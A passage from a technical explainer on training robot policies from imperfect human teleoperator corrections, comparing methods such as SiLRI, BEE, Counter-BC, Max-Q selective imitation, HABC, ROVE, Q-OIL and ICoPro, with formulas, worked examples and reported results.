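Suppose the critic's preferred action is typically 1 mm off at both stages, while the novice's is typically 0.5 mm off when carrying and 2 mm off when inserting. By the gain formula, the policy should go 80% of the way from the critic's action to the novice's when carrying and 20% when inserting, which gives error variances of 0.2 and 0.8 mm². If the engineer uses 50% for both, the variances rise to 0.31 and 1.25 mm², and the insertion is worse than if the policy had ignored the novice. The best single percentage for both stages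 is 32%, but the variance when carrying is then 0.49 mm², more than double the 0.2 mm² achieved with separate percentages.

Real operators vary in this way. Before building their system, Zhao and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 20 demonstrations of a robot arm hanging a Chinese knot, a soft cord ornament, on a small hook. The operator acted almost the same way each time when picking up the knot, but the actions scattered widely in the states that needed precision. The system, SiLRI ("State-wise Lagrangian Reinforcement learning from suboptimal Interventions"), uses this scatter to set the imitation weight. Scatter is useful for this because a program can measure it without anyone knowing the right action.

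### SiLRI: a margin that widens with the operator's spread

SiLRI trains a network, β, to predict what the operator would do. For each state it outputs a Gaussian distribution with a mean action β(s) and a spread σ(s), the standard deviation averaged over the six directions in which the arm can move and turn. The network learns from the demonstrations and corrections in an intervention buffer like HIL-SERL's. Zhao and colleagues update it only when 50 new samples have arrived, and then for only 50 steps. With continuous training, it would fit the recorded actions increasingly closely and its spread would shrink towards zero, making every operator look certain.

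The policy's action should then stay within a margin of the operator's mean:

$$\lVert \pi(s) - \beta(s)\rVert^2 \;\le\; 6\,\sigma(s) + 0.1$$

Actions run from −1 to 1 in each direction. The 6 is the number of directions, and the 0.1 gives the policy some freedom even when the operator's actions don't vary.

A *Lagrange multiplier*, λ(s), enforces the margin. It is a weight that grows for as long as a constraint is broken and shrinks once the constraint holds. In SiLRI it comes from another network, which training adjusts to minimise

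$$L_\lambda = -\,\lambda(s)\,\big[\,\lVert \pi(s) - \beta(s)\rVert^2 - 6\,\sigma(s) - 0.1\,\big]$$

Suppose the squared distance between the policy's action and the operator's mean is 0.5. If the spread is 0.02, the margin is 0.22 and the bracket is +0.28, so training raises λ. If the spread is 0.1, the margin is 0.7 and the bracket is −0.2, so training lowers λ towards zero. The same disagreement therefore pulls the policy towards the operator when the operator is consistent, but has little or no effect when the operator is erratic.

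The multiplier acts as the imitation weight in the policy's own loss:

$$L_\pi = \frac{-\,Q(s,\pi(s)) \;+\; \lambda(s)\,\lVert \pi(s)-\beta(s)\rVert^2}{1+\lambda(s)}$$

Copying gets 75% of the total weight at λ = 3 and 23% at λ = 0.3, and the critic gets the rest. Dividing by 1 + λ stops a large multiplier from producing huge training steps. For the same reason, the multiplier's network learns at a hundredth of the rate of the other networks, so λ responds slowly when the margin changes.

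If the critic's top-rated action is at a squared distance of 0.5 from the operator's mean, and ratings fall off equally in all directions from that action, the policy moves all the way to it when the operator's spread is 0.1. With a spread of 0.02, the policy stops at the margin, which is √(0.22/0.5), or about two thirds, of the way there. Even with no spread, it would move 45% of the way. SiLRI therefore constrains the policy fairly loosely in practice. The derivation in Zhao and colleagues' appendix compares the squared distance with the *square* of the spread, which would make the spread's part of the margin 50 times smaller at σ = 0.02.

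The imitation target in each state is the operator's mean action, so one slip among twenty otherwise identical corrections moves the target by a twentieth of the slip. The slip also slightly increases the spread of the corrections.

### How SiLRI did on real robots

Zhao and colleagues trained SiLRI on eight tasks with two kinds of robot arm, for 40 to 65 minutes per task. The tasks included opening a cabinet, folding a rag and inserting a USB plug. They compared it with HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and ConRFT, which combines a critic with imitation at a fixed weight of 0.5. An attempt counted as a success only if nobody intervened.

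In the reported experiments, SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. On the cabinet task, SiLRI took about 15 minutes and HIL-SERL about 35. HG-DAgger was ahead for the first ten minutes, as expected, because it copies the operator and doesn't wait for a critic to learn. On the knot task, though, HG-DAgger's success later fell to 40% as more poor interventions entered the data, while SiLRI reached a stable 100% after an hour.

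After training, each policy made 15 attempts at each of four tasks under normal conditions, and 15 more in which someone moved the object while the robot was working. In Push-T, the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. Each cell in the table gives the success rate without the disturbance, then with it.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ConRFT | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a bin | 93%, 7% | 93%, 33% | 100%, 47% | 100%, 93% |
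| Push-T | 53%, 27% | 27%, 20% | 47%, 27% | 67%, 47% |
| Hang the knot | 53%, 27% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 53% |
| Pick up a spoon | 87%, 27% | 47%, 27% | 87%, 60% | 87%, 80% |

The knot result is large enough to be convincing despite the small number of attempts, but 15 successes in 15 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of about 80%. On the undisturbed Push-T task, SiLRI had two more successes than HG-DAgger. HIL-SERL probably did poorly partly because objects could move up to 30 cm along each axis, whereas Zhao and colleagues say that earlier work allowed less than 10 cm. SiLRI's weak point was the gripper, which is controlled by a separate network that only copies the operator. Under disturbance, the gripper often failed to close on the knot.

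Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the loss one at a time on the bin task to see which mattered. Performance dropped sharply without the critic. Without copying, the policy ended up about as good but took 13 minutes longer. With the multiplier fixed at 0.5, the policy at first learned as fast as full SiLRI and succeeded without help after ten minutes, but it got worse as suboptimal interventions accumulated.

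The comparison shows that 0.5 was a bad constant, but not that the weight has to differ between states. In SiLRI the average multiplier starts above 1 and settles around 0.3, so the full system also imitates the operator less as training goes on. A single weight that fell over time might have provided much of the benefit, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test one. They also ran the comparison on only one task.

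There is even less evidence on weak operators. In the main experiments, one person operated the robot for all the methods on a given task. For Push-T, Zhao and colleagues added a comparison between a skilled operator, who needed 99 steps on average to finish an episode, and an unskilled one, who needed 125. SiLRI held a success rate of around 74% over the last ten minutes of training. HG-DAgger averaged 63% at the end, with a lower confidence bound of 40%. But these figures each come from two training runs, one per operator, which is too few to separate the effect of skill from ordinary variation between runs. The unskilled operator was also only about a quarter slower, and the step averages include only successful episodes, so they don't show how often this person failed.

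The operators also had a written procedure, which was to complete the first three to five episodes themselves, let the robot explore after a serious deviation, and step in earlier if the same deviation happened twice. Zhao and colleagues admit that nobody can follow it strictly. SiLRI's Gaussian describes only what the operator does once in control, so it can't account for someone who steps in at the wrong time. *GAINS*, from some of the same researchers, addresses that problem.

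### BEE: a separate tolerance for each direction of movement

SiLRI averages the spread over all directions, so an operator who is erratic in one direction loosens the margin in the others. Suppose the novice's spread is 0.02 in five directions and 0.5 in the twist. The average is 0.1, which gives a margin of 0.7. The policy may then depart from the novice by a squared distance of 0.5 sideways, where the novice hardly ever varies.

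BEE, the system in *BEE*, gives each direction its own tolerance. It starts from a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. The researchers freeze this model and train a small policy that adjusts its proposals. A *correction model* learns from past interventions how a person would change a given proposal, and it predicts an average change and a spread σᵢ for each number i in the action. If â is the proposal plus the average change, the constraint is

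$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

where D is how many numbers the action contains and ε was 0.3 on the task the researchers describe most fully. As in SiLRI, a multiplier for each state enforces the limit. A further term keeps the adjusted action near the frozen model's proposal.

For example, an action might consist of only two numbers, a sideways movement with a spread of 0.15 and a twist with a spread of 0.45. A departure of 0.3 in the twist alone gives 0.22, which is within the constraint's limit. The same departure in the sideways movement alone gives 2.0, nearly seven times the limit. In the researchers' data on charging a phone, the spread of human corrections also varied about threefold between the joints of the arm.

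The correction model needs the proposal as an input because the frozen network doesn't always propose the same action in the same state. Suppose its proposal is 1 mm too far left on one attempt and 3 mm too far left on the next, and the operator moves it to the correct position both times. Based on the state alone, the 1 mm and 3 mm corrections look inconsistent, but a model that also receives the proposals can learn that the operator is consistent. When the researchers removed this input, the success rate on one task, hanging a packet of snacks on a rack, fell below that of a version with no correction model.

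The BEE experiments covered three real tasks and one simulated task, with 60 attempts each. The main comparison was with RLT, which adjusts the same frozen model but stores human corrections in place of the model's proposals, regardless of how consistent the corrections are.

| Task | Frozen model alone | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in a phone charger | 90% | 58% | 100% |
| Hang a snack packet | 0% | 22% | 85% |
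| Align a cloth | 37% | 73% | 90% |
| Place a bowl (simulated) | 28% | 77% | 90% |

Averaged over the tasks, people controlled the robot 31% of the time with BEE and 49% with RLT. Every method had the same amount of robot data, 90 episodes on each real task. RLT reached 97% on the charger task when given about three times the online data, so part of BEE's advantage there is that it learns faster.

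Training on an operator's corrections can make a policy worse. On the charger task, the frozen model succeeded 90% of the time, and further training with DAgger to copy the operator reduced its success rate to 63%.

*BEE* also reports 0% success for SiLRI and HIL-SERL on the snack and bowl tasks, but these results are weak evidence about their methods. Both trained their policies from scratch, and *BEE* states that tens of episodes are far too few for that on tasks lasting up to a minute. A fairer test of the separate tolerances replaced them with a single tolerance for each state and left the rest of BEE unchanged. Success did not change on the charger task, which was already nearly solved, but on the snack packet it was far lower than with the full system.

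The reported variation in these results is between rounds of evaluation, so it doesn't show how much the results would differ after a second training run. *BEE* leaves multiple operators to future work and doesn't compare skilled and unskilled ones.

### Counter-BC: adjusting the labels without a reward

SiLRI and BEE can relax the imitation constraint because a critic then guides the policy. A system that only imitates, such as HG-DAgger, has no other training signal. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* describes a method for such systems, Counter-BC, which needs no reward and no ratings of the operator.

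It treats each recorded action as a rough indication of what the person meant. Around every recorded action a, the program draws a circle of radius Δ and samples nearby actions a′ inside it. The policy then minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\;\sum_{a'\in C(s,a)} \hat\pi_\theta(a'\mid s)\,\log \pi_\theta(a'\mid s)$$

where C(s,a) is the set of actions inside the circle and π̂ is the policy's own distribution, rescaled to add up to 1 over that set. The loss is low when the policy confidently chooses one action inside the circle, and it doesn't matter which. Since a network tends to give similar outputs in similar states, it usually settles on actions that suit several neighbouring circles at once.

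Suppose a novice's movements in three neighbouring states are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6. Plain copying with a flexible network reproduces the jump to 0.9. If the policy only has to stay within Δ = 0.4 of each movement, it can use the same value in all three states, anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. With Δ = 0.2, the only value that fits all three is 0.7. With Δ = 0.1, no single value fits, so the policy has to follow the jump.

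The radius, Δ, is the engineer's estimate of how wrong the operator might be. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* recommends scaling actions to a maximum size of 1 and setting Δ between 0.2 for good operators and 0.5 for poor ones. If Δ is much larger than the operator's actual errors, the policy loses detail it needs and can do worse than plain copying. Training also takes about five times as long.

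Twenty students practised for up to five minutes per task and then demonstrated three simulated tasks. A fourth set of data came from an existing collection by six operators of mixed skill. Counter-BC scored higher than plain copying on all four, by 10% on a driving task at an intersection, 39% on balancing a pole, 21% on moving a can and over 2,000% on car racing. The last figure probably means that plain copying scored close to zero on that task. The same students taught a real robot arm to play air hockey with two minutes of joystick control each. Over 50 rounds of training per method, the Counter-BC policies hit the puck significantly more often than those from plain copying or from two other methods for imperfect data.

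One of those two methods gives more weight to states where the teachers act consistently, which is close to SiLRI's idea without the critic. In the simulations, it did worse than plain copying on two of the four tasks. The tested version was simplified and had no information about which teacher supplied each action, so the result is weak evidence against the idea.

Counter-BC does badly when a task needs several distinct actions in one state. If some operators pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the policy will probably learn only one side. That is harmless if either side works, but if the operators want different things, the policy will serve only some of them.

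### Consistency is not correctness

All three methods look for regularity in the operator's behaviour, and a regular mistake passes that test.

Suppose the correct twist for the plug is +0.5, but a novice who has misunderstood the instructions always twists by about −0.5, with a spread of 0.02 in every direction. The squared distance between the two actions is 1, which exceeds SiLRI's margin of 0.22. Even if the critic has learned the correct twist, the constraint keeps the policy within 0.47 (the square root of 0.22) of the novice's action, so the policy settles at about −0.03 and barely twists the plug.

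Suppose a second novice guesses which way to twist and is right half the time. The mean is 0 and the spread in the twist is 0.5, which makes the margin 0.7. The right action is at a squared distance of 0.25, well inside the margin, so the multiplier falls and the critic can move the policy all the way to +0.5. The guessing novice does less harm than the confident one, even though the guesser's corrections contain no information about the twist.

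BEE has the same difficulty, because its spreads also measure agreement with the operator's past corrections. In a check on held-out interventions, its correction model moved the proposals closer to what the human did in every joint, but a model of a misguided operator could pass this check just as well. BEE keeps every predicted variance at or above 0.02, which limits how strongly any correction, right or wrong, can constrain the policy.

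If the novice always makes the same error, the simplest explanation of the data under Counter-BC is a policy that repeats it. Suppose the novice is always off by 0.3 and Δ is 0.4. The right action is then within Δ of every action the novice takes, but the loss doesn't favour it. If the error is always 0.6, the right action is never within Δ. The simulated teachers' errors were all centred on the right action, so the simulations couldn't reveal this problem. The students' errors may have included some shared bias, but nobody measured it.

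*Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* copies a stored action only if a critic rates it above the policy's own action, which avoids giving extra weight to consistent mistakes. The critic must already be good enough to compare the two actions.

High spread is also ambiguous. Two skilled operators who grasp from opposite sides look like one erratic operator, and so does an operator who has just corrected a mistake. In the second case, the spread is useful. If the misguided novice realises the mistake after thirty takeovers and starts twisting the right way, nine correct takeovers create enough disagreement to bring the correct action inside SiLRI's margin, assuming all takeovers count equally. The policy is then free to follow the critic, but imitating the operator's mean would still make it twist the wrong way, because the mean is still on the wrong side of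 zero, at −0.27.

### When the spread is based on too little data

A low spread may also mean only that the operator has rarely been in that state. A single correction has no spread. With a few, the usual estimate is too low on average, because the program measures the scatter around the mean of those same few actions. If the true spread is 0.1 and the corrections are independent, a model fitted separately to one state would give these averages:

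| Corrections in the state | Estimated spread | SiLRI margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.084 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.096 | 0.68 |

The correct margin is 0.7. For the earlier example's disagreement, a squared distance of 0.5, the multiplier would rise after one or two corrections and fall after five, so an erratic operator has the most influence at the start.

A real network helps by estimating the spread from many similar states together. But the 50 new samples that trigger an update of SiLRI's Gaussian could all come from one takeover, and so from one decision. In states where the operator has never acted, the predicted spread is pure extrapolation. *BEE* acknowledges that its predicted spread is less reliable where corrections are sparse. BEE also updates its correction model even more cautiously than SiLRI, with 12 training steps for every 100 new corrections.

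An engineer can reduce both problems by changing how the program calculates the margin. When there are only a few separate takeovers, the program can use a minimum spread and lower it as more takeovers arrive. When an expert has checked the operator's corrections, the program can replace the spread with the operator's typical distance from the right action, which includes any constant bias. For the novice who always twists the wrong way, that distance is 1 in the twist and 0.02 elsewhere, so the margin rises from 0.22 to 1.2 and the right action falls inside it. The program would need a separate model for each operator, because otherwise a colleague who twists correctly would also lose influence.

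## Using task results to judge each correction

Task results can expose consistent mistakes that measuring consistency can't. For example, if a novice always twists the plug the wrong way, the plug doesn't go in. If the system can detect success, it can use its critic to compare the operator's action with what the policy would have done instead.

### Weighting a correction by its advantage

The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the policy's usual behaviour in the same state:

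$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

V(s) is the critic's estimate of future reward if the policy continues as usual. Suppose the only reward is 1 for inserting the plug, with no discount for taking longer, so that Q and V are probabilities of success. The plug has tilted, and from here the policy succeeds half the time. A correction that straightens the plug raises the chance of success to 80%, an advantage of +0.3, while one that tilts it further lowers the chance to 20%, an advantage of −0.3.

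*Advantage weighting* multiplies the copying loss for each stored action by

$$w = e^{A/\tau}$$

where τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the weights differ. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, give this as the formula behind two widely used algorithms, AWR and AWAC. At τ = 0.3, the good correction gets a weight of 2.72 and the bad one 0.37. If the good correction moves the plug 2 mm to the left and the bad one 2 mm to the right, plain copying settles in the middle, and weighted copying settles 1.5 mm to the left.

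A lower temperature widens the gap between the weights of the good and bad corrections. At τ = 0.1, the good correction counts 400 times as much as the bad one, but a small error in the critic's estimate also has a large effect on the weights.

The weight is never zero, so a bad correction still influences the policy if the buffer holds nothing better for that state. In the earlier example, 2,620 draws moved the policy 93% of the way to a stored action. With a weight of 0.37, the same number of draws would still move it 62% of the way to a bad action.

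### Copying only the better of two actions

*Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, from August 2026, replaces the weight with a choice. For each sampled state, the program takes the stored action a_b and the action a_π that the policy would take now. The critic scores both, and the policy trains towards the winner:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a\in\{a_\pi,\,a_b\}} Q(s,a)$$

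The good correction scores 0.8 against 0.5 for the policy's own action, so the policy copies it in full. The bad correction scores 0.2 against 0.5, so the target is the policy's own action. The copying loss is then zero, and the bad correction has no direct effect, however often the program replays it. The program doesn't need labels showing which stored actions came from a person.

An all-or-nothing rule depends heavily on the critic ranking the two actions correctly. Suppose the policy's action is better by 0.1, and the critic's score for each action is typically off by 0.1. If those errors are independent, the critic scores the worse action higher 24% of the time. Averaging ten critics with independent errors would reduce that to about 1%, but critics trained on the same data share many of their errors. The method averages several critics, but its authors acknowledge that noisy early estimates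 can still select the wrong target. The main weakness of judging corrections by results is that the critic is least accurate at the start, when the policy is poor and corrections matter most.

Improving the critic later may not undo a bad correction that the policy has already adopted. By then, the policy's action and the operator's correction are nearly the same, so choosing between them makes little difference. A better action has to come from the policy's own exploration or from another correction.

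On a real USB task that began with 20 demonstrations, the fastest version of the method reached 99% success in 30 minutes, while HIL-SERL took about five hours to reach 100%. On a simulated peg-insertion task, it reached 99% after about 4,400 training steps, while HIL-SERL reached 100% after 100,000. The experiments don't show how much the selection rule contributed to these gains, because the method also changes how the critic learns and the planned tests of each part are not reported. The experiments also didn't vary the operator's skill. Each of the six methods compared has the same peak success rate on the real USB task as on the simulated peg task, with rates ranging from 30% to 100%. That would be a strange coincidence, which makes independent replication more important.

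### Whose success was it?

The critic in Max-Q selective imitation learns to predict the reward that followed each stored action, including reward from what the operator did next. An operator who takes over usually stays in control for a while, so the critic can credit a bad action for the recovery that came after it.

Suppose each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. The novice twists the plug the wrong way, notices, and finishes the job 80 steps later, which gives the twist a value of 0.99⁸⁰, or 0.45. The policy's own action would have led to success within 20 steps, but only 40% of the time, for a value of 0.33. Because the wrong twist has the higher value, the policy learns to make it, even though it lacks the novice's ability to recover.

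HABC, a June 2026 method by Fang and colleagues, avoids this by limiting which actions get credit or blame for the result. If nobody intervened, the result applies to the whole attempt. If an operator took over, it applies only to the stretch after the last takeover, when the policy is working alone again. The policy's actions before the takeover therefore get no credit for a success that the operator rescued, and the operator's actions get no blame if the policy later fails.

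From these labels the critic learns p(s), the probability that the *current policy* would succeed from state s. The effect of a correction is then the change in p from before it to after it, so a novice's later skill can't make a wrong twist look good. A second output of the critic estimates how many steps remain, using successful attempts only. The program combines them into one weight:

$$g = 1 + \tanh\big[(1-p)\,A_v + p\,A_e\big]$$

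A_v is the change in the log-odds of success, and A_e is how many steps closer to completion the action brought the task, minus the one step it took. The weight depends mostly on whether the action made success more likely when success is doubtful, and mostly on speed when success is nearly certain. If p is 0.95 and the operator hovers for a step without getting closer, A_e is −1 and the weight is 0.26.

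*OHP-RL* also compares scores, but uses a sigmoid function to turn the difference between the operator's score and the policy's into a number between 0 and 1. The table shows how strongly each design would use the two corrections from the tilted plug, assuming for A_e that each correction brings the task one step closer to completion.

| Design | Good correction | Bad correction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | 1 | 1 |
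| Advantage weighting, τ = 0.3 | 2.72 | 0.37 |
| HABC | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| *OHP-RL* | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Max-Q selective imitation | 1 | 0 |

*OHP-RL* barely distinguishes good corrections from bad ones. When the only reward is 1 for success, two scores can differ by at most about 1. This keeps the target weight between 0.27 and 0.73, so the worst correction still has more than a third of the influence of the best.

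Its experiments also suggest that limiting the guidance to states where the operator had intervened mattered more than using the critic to judge each correction. On a task where the arm presses a bell, the full method reached 100% success, while a constant weight of 0.5 in every state gave 76%. A third version set the weight without using the critic, aiming for 0.5 where the operator had intervened and close to zero elsewhere. It also reached 100%, but took 3.0 seconds per attempt instead of the full method's 2.4.

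### What HABC's gains come from

Fang and colleagues tested HABC on three two-armed tasks with soft objects. They began with supervised fine-tuning, training a pretrained vision-language-action model on 200 demonstrations per task. Each later round added 100 robot attempts, and an operator took over in about half of those that were failing. The table gives success rates over 50 trials.

| Task | Demonstrations only | HABC, first phase | HABC, best later version |
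|---|---|---|---|
| Put a marker in a pouch and zip it | 36% | 60% | 92% |
| Open a paper bag and insert a bottle | 44% | 78% | 88% |
| Fill a snack bag and pull it closed | 12% | 22% | 38% |

The headline gains on the three tasks, from 36, 44 and 12% to 92, 88 and 38%, include the benefit of several extra rounds of data. They also come from the best of several saved versions, which tends to overstate the result. The first phase is a fairer comparison because all the methods that trained on new attempts had the same budget. In that phase, HABC did best on every task. Training on an equal mix of demonstrations and corrections, without weights, did worse than training on demonstrations alone on two of the three tasks.

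In that first phase, however, HABC gave every correction a weight of 1 and used the critic only to weight the robot's own successful actions. Fang and colleagues began to weight corrections once the critic had learned from enough attempts. The delay prevents an untrained critic from down-weighting good corrections, but it also gives every early mistake by the operator full weight.

The average weight on corrections was 1.0, 1.1 and 0.95 on the three tasks, while the average weight on the robot's own successful actions was between 0.68 and 0.86. Individual corrections got different weights, but these operators usually finished the task after taking over, and the critic lowered the weight on their corrections little on average. The results are good evidence for weighting the robot's experience by outcome, but weak evidence that HABC can cope with a poor operator.

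### Labelling bad corrections instead of discarding them

*ROVE* (2026), also from June, deals with operators who perform badly just as they take control of the robot. The robot is a humanoid with dexterous hands, and the operator controls it by moving their own body while wearing a virtual-reality headset. The operator's pose never quite matches the robot's at takeover. Even skilled operators hesitate, pull the hand back or spend time adjusting before they make progress.

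*ROVE* splits a takeover into an adaptation stage and a recovery stage. It penalizes every step by 1 and the end of the adaptation stage by 500, the same penalty as for a failed attempt. States before that point therefore have a low value, whether the robot was getting into trouble or the operator was fumbling, and states after it have a high value.

Its critic is also optimistic by design, because training penalises underestimates more than overestimates. The value of a state therefore reflects how well attempts can go from there. Suppose that after similar takeovers, half of the attempts need another 100 steps and half need another 200. An ordinary critic would learn the average, −150. If underestimates count nine times as much as overestimates, the critic learns −110, so the slower attempts hardly lower the value of the state.

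The program then labels each short sequence of actions as positive if its advantage is in the top 30% and negative otherwise. The policy trains on all the sequences and receives the label as part of its instruction. When the robot runs, the program compares what the policy would do under each label and moves its output away from the negative version and towards the positive one. A bad correction is therefore still useful as an example of what to avoid. Because the cut-off is relative, the top 30% counts as positive even if most of the data is poor, and a good correction gets a negative label if enough other sequences score higher.

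Over three rounds of data collection, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% for erasing marks from a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% for putting bread into a toaster. HG-DAgger, which used the same kind of takeovers, did worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations, and its robot often hesitated the way the operators had.

The evidence for placing the penalty after the adaptation stage is weaker. With other settings equal, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover reduced success on the whiteboard task from 65% to 50%, a difference of three attempts out of 20 that could easily be chance.

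Recap, Physical Intelligence's method for training its robots on demonstrations, corrections and their own experience, appears to rely more on the operator's judgment than *ROVE* does. *π*0.6* (2025) describes a policy that receives an input indicating whether an action had a high advantage, as *ROVE*'s policy does. But according to *ROVE*, Recap treats all human interventions as positive, whatever the critic would have estimated. This avoids the problem of an inaccurate early critic when the operator is an expert, but it trains the policy to treat a novice's mistakes as good behaviour.

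*ROVE* outperformed its own version of Recap on average. In that version, the operator's actions counted as positive only after the adaptation stage, and the critic also learned differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trusting the operator.

### Q-OIL: a bonus for trying what the operator did

Teegavarapu and colleagues designed Q-OIL so that the critic can evaluate corrections after the policy has tried them, because the corrections in their study were often poor. Q-OIL adds a small bonus b to the reward at every step where the operator is in control. This makes the policy more likely to try the operator's actions, and the task results then show whether they work.

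A bonus for the operator's action can also reward the robot's mistake, because a critic passes value backwards. It scores an action by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 and the discount is 0.95. If the policy has learned to act as the operator did in the next state, a single critic adds 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 to the value of the robot's last action before the takeover, which is the action that made help necessary.

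The effect is much worse in a long takeover because the bonuses add up. A three-second takeover of 60 steps has 60 bonuses. The table shows how much value the bonus adds to different actions.

| Action | One critic, one-step takeover | One critic, 60-step takeover | Q-OIL's two critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's first action | 0.100 | 1.91 | 0.1 |
| Robot's last action before the takeover | 0.095 | 1.81 | 0 |
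| Robot's action ten steps before the takeover | 0.060 | 1.14 | 0 |

Inserting the plug earns a reward of only 1, so a policy that followed the single critic would do better by getting into trouble than by completing the task.

Q-OIL prevents this by training two critics on the same data. The task critic learns from the task reward alone:

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

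The optimistic critic adds the bonus at the current step, but takes the value of the next state from the task critic:

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + b + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

Here b is zero unless the operator was in control. The task critic never includes a bonus, so no bonus can propagate to earlier steps. The policy maximises the optimistic critic's score and also copies the operator with a small fixed imitation weight of about 0.1.

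The bonus lets the policy try corrections that look slightly worse than its own choice. In the tilted-plug example, the bad correction scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, well below the policy's 0.5. A correction with a value of 0.45 would score 0.55, and the policy would try it. When the policy later makes that movement without help, the program stores it with no bonus. After one bonus and nine such repetitions, the average bonus falls to 0.01, and the critic's estimate depends almost entirely on the movement's results. The imitation term doesn't fade this way, so it can keep pulling the policy weakly towards a wrong correction.

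### How well Q-OIL worked

In the test with people, four participants each trained six methods on two simulated tasks, for a total of 48 training runs. Q-OIL had the highest success rates and needed fewer interventions than the alternatives. HIL-SERL failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps available, far fewer than it usually has.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained model on two tasks for a two-armed robot. The comparison method combined a critic with imitation but had no bonus, so it was the same as Q-OIL with b set to zero.

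| Task | Without the bonus | Q-OIL | Evaluation attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 30 |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 10 |

The gap between the two policies on the bottle task is too large to be due to chance in the evaluation. On the pouring task, the gap was seven successes to three, which would happen by chance nearly one time in five if the policies were equally good. Both results seem to come from one training run per method. Operators controlled the robot less with Q-OIL, for 18% of the steps compared with 25% on the bottle task, and 11% compared with 24% on the pouring task.

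An engineer doesn't seem to need an exact value for the bonus. In simulation, success hardly changed as the bonus rose from 0.01 to 0.5. With a single critic, however, performance fell as the bonus grew. In a toy version where the learner had to cross a 20-by-20 grid, the single critic overvalued so many squares that the learner got stuck.

Another simulation varied the quality of the corrections, which came from partly trained policies with success rates from 42% to 94%, or from a perfect one. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the worst corrections, though copying methods such as HG-DAgger were competitive when the corrections were perfect. Even the weak policies were broadly aimed at the right goal, so the test doesn't show what would happen with an operator who has misunderstood the task. The sweep over the bonus also used a simulated operator, and a bonus of 0.5 would give a confident novice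 a lot of influence until the learned policy had tried the novice's approach.

### When the reward omits something the operator wants

Everything so far assumes that the reward measures what matters. Suppose a cup of coffee is beside the socket, and the operator keeps steering the plug around it because a spill would ruin the computer. The reward depends only on whether the plug goes in and how soon. The direct route takes 20 steps and the detour takes 35. At a discount of 0.99 per step, the direct route is worth 0.82 and the detour 0.70.

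The operator is right, but Max-Q selective imitation rejects the correction. HABC would give a sideways step a weight of about 0.28 when success is 90% likely, because the step brings the plug no closer. Q-OIL's bonus would probably lead the policy to try the detour, but the policy would drift back towards the direct route as the bonus faded. Unlike the inaccuracy of an early critic, this problem gets worse with more training, because a critic that predicts the reward more accurately also more reliably rejects corrections that address what the reward omits.

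Judging corrections by task results preserves an operator's preference if that preference also affects success. In the bell task, the policy was rewarded for pressing the bell, and the operator intervened when the arm came in from the side. Without this guidance, the policy tended to rush and slide sideways near the bell. A sideways approach could also tip the bell over and lose the reward, so the critic had some basis for favoring the operator's corrections, and *OHP-RL* gave its highest weights to states near the bell. The same study found that critics were harder to train on tasks where success was ambiguous or variable, such as moving a bag of sand. On those tasks, a critic may reject a good correction because it hasn't learned which actions lead to success.

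Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, start from the assumption that both the corrections and the reward are flawed. In their method, ICoPro, a person reviews recorded segments and picks out moments where a different action would have been better. The correction then changes the critic directly, through a *margin loss*:

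$$L = \max_a\big[\,Q(s,a) + \ell(a)\,\big] - Q(s,a^h)$$

where a^h is the person's action and ℓ(a) is zero for that action and a fixed margin for every other. If the critic scores "left" at 0.6 and the person's "right" at 0.4, and the margin is 0.1, the loss is 0.3. It reaches zero only when "right" scores at least 0.1 higher than "left".

After fitting the corrections, ICoPro trains the critic on the imperfect reward while keeping the margin loss. The reward can weaken the effect of a bad correction, but it can't simply override a good one, as it can when the critic alone determines whether a correction is used. The training also keeps the critic close to its earlier choices in states that nobody corrected, which makes learning more stable.

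In most of the tests, learning from both a flawed reward and flawed corrections worked better than learning from either alone. In the video game *Boxing*, a simulated teacher scored 66. A system trained only on the reward scored 2, one trained only on the teacher's corrections scored 25, and ICoPro, which uses both, scored 62. ICoPro was robust when fewer than a quarter of the corrections were random. With half of them random, it did significantly better than the teacher, though random mistakes are the easiest kind to outweigh.

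Jiang and colleagues also tested an omitted preference with real people. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, the reward did not properly credit rescuing divers. With fewer than 500 corrections, people taught the system to rescue an average of 3.2 divers per game. The simulated teacher, which had learned from the reward over 46 times as many steps, rescued 1.9, and a policy that only copied the people's corrections rescued 2.1. The filter in Max-Q selective imitation would probably have rejected many of those corrections.

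ICoPro protects an operator's misconceptions along with their good preferences. The critic can't distinguish an operator who sees a danger the reward omits from one who is mistaken, since in both cases the operator repeats a correction that scores badly. An engineer should therefore log the corrections the critic rejects and find out what any repeated ones are for. If they are meant to avoid passing over the coffee cup, the best remedy is to change the reward. A penalty of 0.2 for passing over the cup lowers the direct route's score from 0.82 to about 0.62, so the critic also rates the detour higher, at 0.70.

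## Learning from the fact that the operator stepped in

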